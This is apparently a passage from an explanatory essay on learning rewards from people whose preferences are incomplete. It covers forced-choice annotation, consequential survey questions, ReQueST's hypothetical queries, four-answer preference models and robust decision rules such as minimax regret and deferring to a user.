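The proof assumes that the possible prizes form a compact metric space, which any finite list of prizes does. For the patient, U could contain one function that counts years and another that measures their quality. The value of A+ is at least as high as that of A under both functions and higher under one, so A+ is better. One function is higher for A+ than for B and the other is higher for B, so those two are incomparable. Adding the sum of the two functions to U would not change the preferences, because the sum ranks two options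 the same way whenever both functions do. The set is unique apart from additions and rescalings of this kind.

### Two utilities for the locked Vault

Suppose two utility functions fit everything a person has ever chosen. Both value "left" at 1 and "right" at 0.6, but one values entering the Vault at −5 and the other at 1,000. While the Vault stays locked, both functions rank left above right, so the person prefers left. The different values for the Vault don't affect any available choice. A person with incomplete preferences therefore doesn't need a view on Savage's impossible constant acts to choose well among possible acts.

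If going right opens the Vault with probability 0.001, the two functions value it at

0.999 · 0.6 + 0.001 · (−5) = 0.594 and 0.999 · 0.6 + 0.001 · 1,000 = 1.599.

Left is still worth 1, so the functions now disagree and the two actions are incomparable, even though the person's tastes are the same and only the lock has changed.

The same pair of functions could describe a person who has no view about the Vault, or a developer who does not yet know the person's view. Asking more questions can reduce the developer's uncertainty, but if the person has no preference, there is none to discover, although being asked may lead them to form one.

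### What a forced choice records

Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs of clips that their contractors could not compare. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common workaround based on attributing the missing answer to irrationality.

A form that offers only two answers can record preferences that annotators don't have. Suppose annotators compare replies that recommend treatments A, A+ and B, and pick at random between B and either of the others because they cannot compare them. With A and B alone, the choices split evenly and the reward model gives both the same score, as it would if everyone found them equally good. When A+ is added, no set of scores can match the choices, because B ties with both A and A+ while most annotators prefer A+ to A. If each pair appears equally often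 and 90% of annotators prefer A+ to A, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A+ a score of 0.58, B a score of 0 and A a score of −0.58.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The random answers weaken a clear preference and create two preferences that nobody has. Training can then magnify the difference in reward. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, a reward lead of 0.58 multiplies the odds of recommending A+ instead of B by about 100,000.

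Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if an annotator has to choose between incomparable options, a system that learns from the choices will model the annotator as less than fully rational. An annotator who sees the same pair on two days may choose at random and reverse the earlier answer. A learner that assumes complete preferences has to treat the reversal as a mistake.

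### Questions whose answers change nothing

People may also answer carelessly when nothing depends on what they say. Economists face this problem when they use surveys to value goods that nobody trades. Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, call a question consequential if respondents believe their answers might influence a decision they care about. Any answer to an inconsequential question serves the respondent equally well, so standard economic theory does not predict which one they will give.

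The theory predicts that people will vote the same way in a consequential vote whatever the size of its influence. Suppose a group votes on whether everyone should pay $10 for an item worth v dollars to one voter, and a successful vote takes effect with probability p. When that voter's ballot decides the result, voting yes instead of no is worth p(v − 10). For any positive p, this has the same sign as v − 10, so a voter who values the item at more than $10 should vote yes. At p = 0, both votes are worth the same whatever v is. The argument assumes that everyone must pay if the vote takes effect and that the vote doesn't affect any other offer.

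Carson, Groves and colleagues tested this at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona (*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, 2004). Groups of visitors voted on whether each member should pay $10 for a ticket stub from the game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive baseball games played. If a majority voted yes, the roll of a ten-sided die determined whether the vote took effect. Each person took part in only one version.

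| Chance that a successful vote takes effect | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% | 58 | 60.3% |

The four groups whose vote could count did not differ significantly from one another. The group whose vote could not count differed from the others combined (p = 0.04), and a further analysis suggested that its members' valuations were also more variable. The 60.3% figure comes from only 58 voters, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. An earlier experiment by Cummings and Taylor found that the share of yes votes did vary with the chance that the vote would take effect. Carson and colleagues suspect that people in that experiment thought a yes vote might lead to the good being provided in some other way. When Carson and colleagues deliberately gave voters a chance of getting the ticket free,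 the share of yes votes rose to 58% in one version and 71% in another.

Surveys about things that have not happened yet can still be accurate if the answers can affect what happens. Carson and Groves cite a Rhode Island survey on water supply that informed a policy decision. At a price of $250, 48% of respondents were in favour, and 46% voted yes in the binding referendum that followed.

By this reasoning, a question about the Vault is inconsequential if the lock never fails, but can be consequential if it fails once in a thousand attempts. When the Vault's value has zero weight, it can't harm a policy, but a person also has no incentive to report it accurately. The incentive can also be missing for reachable outcomes, because an annotator who will never use the trained system may have no stake in the answer, even if it changes what the system does. The theory implies only that self-interest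 gives such annotators no reason to take care, not that they answer falsely.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Developers can fill some of the gaps in their data by showing people behaviour that no system has produced. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a runaway train that will hit the people on its track unless the conductor diverts it onto another. When one of the tracks is empty, a conductor who wants to minimize deaths makes the same choice as one who refuses to harm anyone by acting, so recorded cases of that kind fit both reward functions. To tell them apart, someone has to ask about a train heading for several people, with fewer people on the other track.

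Their method, called ReQueST, first trains a model of how the environment behaves. It then searches for a trajectory x that maximizes

J(x) + λ log p(x),

where p(x) is how probable the trajectory is under the environment model and J(x) measures how useful a label for it would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J, which favour

- disagreement among several reward networks
- high predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the reward model overrates
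- low predicted reward, to find unsafe behaviour
- distance from the trajectories that already have labels.

A user labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward networks train on the labels, and the cycle repeats. All users in these experiments were simulated, with labels computed from a known reward.

In one test, a system had to reach a goal region without entering a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal and rarely came near the trap, but after training it started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. Reward models trained only on real practice runs detected none of the unsafe states, and the resulting policies entered the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST could query any position, including those near the trap. Its reward model detected every unsafe state, and its policy never entered the trap.

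The constant λ controls how realistic the queries are. With λ = 0, a query can include steps that the environment would not allow, while a very large λ restricts queries to what the environment model predicts. Unrealistic queries were essential in the navigation task, which Reddy and colleagues had designed to require them. An intermediate λ worked best for recognizing handwritten digits that were absent from the initial labels. The most realistic queries worked best in a car-racing game, where the car started from the same kinds of position in training and testing, so there was less to gain from unrealistic ones. Reddy and colleagues also point out that unrealistic scenes can be hard for a person to interpret, although this is not a problem for a simulated user that computes its labels.

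*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with human contractors. The system had to eat apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. In two further shifts, totalling ten hours, contractors watched clips generated by that model and drew a curve rating each moment from −1 to 1. The finished system ate two of the three apples on average. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were contractors' own mistakes while exploring. Removing the exploration runs that contained falls did not significantly change the system's safety, so people could teach it to avoid the edge without anyone first falling off.

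Neither version of ReQueST let the user decline to answer. A "neutral" label earns a fixed reward between those for "unsafe" and "good", and a contractor's curve assigns a value to every moment. The method can therefore supply missing data, but it cannot record that a user's preferences are incomplete.

The difficulty of a question also affects how much can be learned from the answer. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. The doctor minimizes expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If tests always settle the diagnosis, doctors with c = 0.1 and c = 0.5 act identically, so no number of observations can tell them apart. But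 if a patient has a 30% chance of a heart attack, only the doctor with c = 0.1 provides treatment, and an observer can distinguish the two.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that each doctor has a single value of c. A doctor with incomplete preferences might instead have a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4. A researcher would most want to ask about patients whose risk falls inside that range, but the doctor has no preference to report for them.

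Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use gaps in earlier teaching to choose the next question. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully avoiding a laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot detects from the demonstrations which features the teacher neglected, so it stays confident about how the laptop affects the reward but completely uncertain about how distance from the person does. Standard methods, which pick the comparison with the greatest expected information, then choose pairs of movements that differ in that distance. The robot also tells the teacher which feature to focus on.

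In simulation, this improved on ordinary active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the flat belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The method leaves an undetermined weight uncertain, whereas the reward model in the gibberish example kept whatever value training happened to leave. But the method assumes a list of candidate features, so it cannot represent uncertainty about a feature that nobody listed.

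### Learning from pairs that people cannot compare

Drago and colleagues make "incomparable" one of four possible answers, alongside a preference for either option and indifference. They assume that the person judges each option by several objectives, such as the speed and safety of a self-driving car. If δ lists the first option's lead on each of d objectives, the probabilities of the four answers are proportional to

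- first option preferred: exp(Σδᵢ / 2)
- second option preferred: exp(−Σδᵢ / 2)
- indifferent: exp(a)
- incomparable: exp(g · √d · std(δ) + b).

The standard deviation std(δ) is large when one option is better on some objectives and worse on others. The constants a and b describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and g describes how sensitive the person is to conflict. The table shows three cases with a = 1, b = 0 and g = 1. The last column gives the chance that the person picks the first option if the form only lets them choose one of the two.

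| Lead in speed and safety | First preferred | Indifferent | Incomparable | Picks first if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 94% | 5% | 2% | Over 99.9% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 48% | 17% | 50% |
| 4 and −4 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 98% | 50% |

Forced choices make the last two rows identical, although one compares two equal journeys and the other compares a fast, dangerous journey with a slow, safe one. Allowing four answers makes it possible to tell the rows apart.

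What the learner can recover depends on the number of objectives. With unlimited and sufficiently varied data, it can always recover the sum of the objectives, and so find the policy with the highest total. With two objectives, it can also recover the individual rewards, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of individual rewards fit the data equally well. Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, this holds only approximately for weightings far from equal, and with more than three the guarantees become vacuous.

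Fitting the model is harder than fitting ordinary comparisons. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves as they require has a convex loss, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution. The possible error grows with the share of incomparable pairs. The results assume that the developer knows the number of objectives and that rewards are weighted sums of known features.

An annotator may also label a pair "incomparable" because the question is ambiguous or because they lack information. Drago and colleagues set these cases aside and study only conflicts between objectives. A developer would need to find out why an annotator chose the label before treating it as evidence of a conflict.

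### How to act without a complete ranking

A policy must act at every step, even when it cannot rank its options, so acting doesn't show that it has complete preferences. If a system picks A over B and also picks B over A+, it has not shown that it values B more than A+, because it may be choosing at random among options it cannot rank.

Random picking can leave a system worse off after a series of choices. It might swap A+ for B, then B for A. Neither swap is a mistake on its own, but A is a worse treatment than A+. The system can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, according to every utility in its set. To do this, it has to keep a record of its earlier options, because the current option alone does not show what it gave up.

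Other rules choose between incomparable options directly. In the Vault example, where going right opens the lock with probability 0.001, they give different answers:

| Rule | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case value | 1 | 0.594 | Left |
| Highest average over the two utilities | 1 | 1.097 | Right |
| Smallest worst-case regret, without randomizing | 0.599 | 0.406 | Right |
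| Keep a default unless every utility favours a change | Not needed | Not needed | The default |

The first rule is a form of pessimism. For the regret rule, lower figures are better.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a worst-case rule for all reward functions that fit the data. They observe that most existing methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and act as if it were correct, without estimating what that could cost. When the task is to find a good policy, their rule chooses the π that achieves

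min over π of max over R in F of [J*(R) − J(π, R)],

where F is the set of reward functions that fit, J(π, R) is the policy's expected return under R, and J*(R) is the best return possible. The resulting number, which they call the uninformativeness of the data, is the loss that even the most careful choice might suffer.

While the Vault is locked, the uninformativeness is zero, because left is best under both reward functions. With the faulty lock, the rule goes left about 40% of the time and right about 60%, and the uninformativeness is 0.242. The increase shows the developer that the same data no longer settle the choice.

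The rule can also select a reward function instead of a policy. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the most robust choice may then be a function that does not fit the data. If the Vault must be worth either −5 or 1,000, the value that minimizes the largest error is 497.5, halfway between them. A policy trained on that value would always go right and could lose 0.406, so a robust reward function does not guarantee a robust policy.

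The answer still depends on which values the developer considers possible. If the developer allowed the Vault a value of up to 1 million instead of 1,000, the rule would go right more than 99.9% of the time. Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to between 0 and 1, which prevents such extremes, but someone has to decide what the limits mean for an outcome nobody has seen. Lazzati and Metelli developed a full algorithm only for estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and their experiment is a proof of concept.

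A system can also leave the decision to a person. Benavoli and colleagues model an assistant that can act, defer to its user or do nothing, for example when a customer asks a shop for a refund. If the user is perfectly rational, the assistant always accepts supervision. If the user sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant accepts it only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the user wants. A network that outputs a single score for each option does not represent that uncertainty. Deferring works well when the user has information that the assistant lacks. But a user who finds the options incomparable may answer at random, and an assistant that records the answer as a preference has recreated the forced choice.
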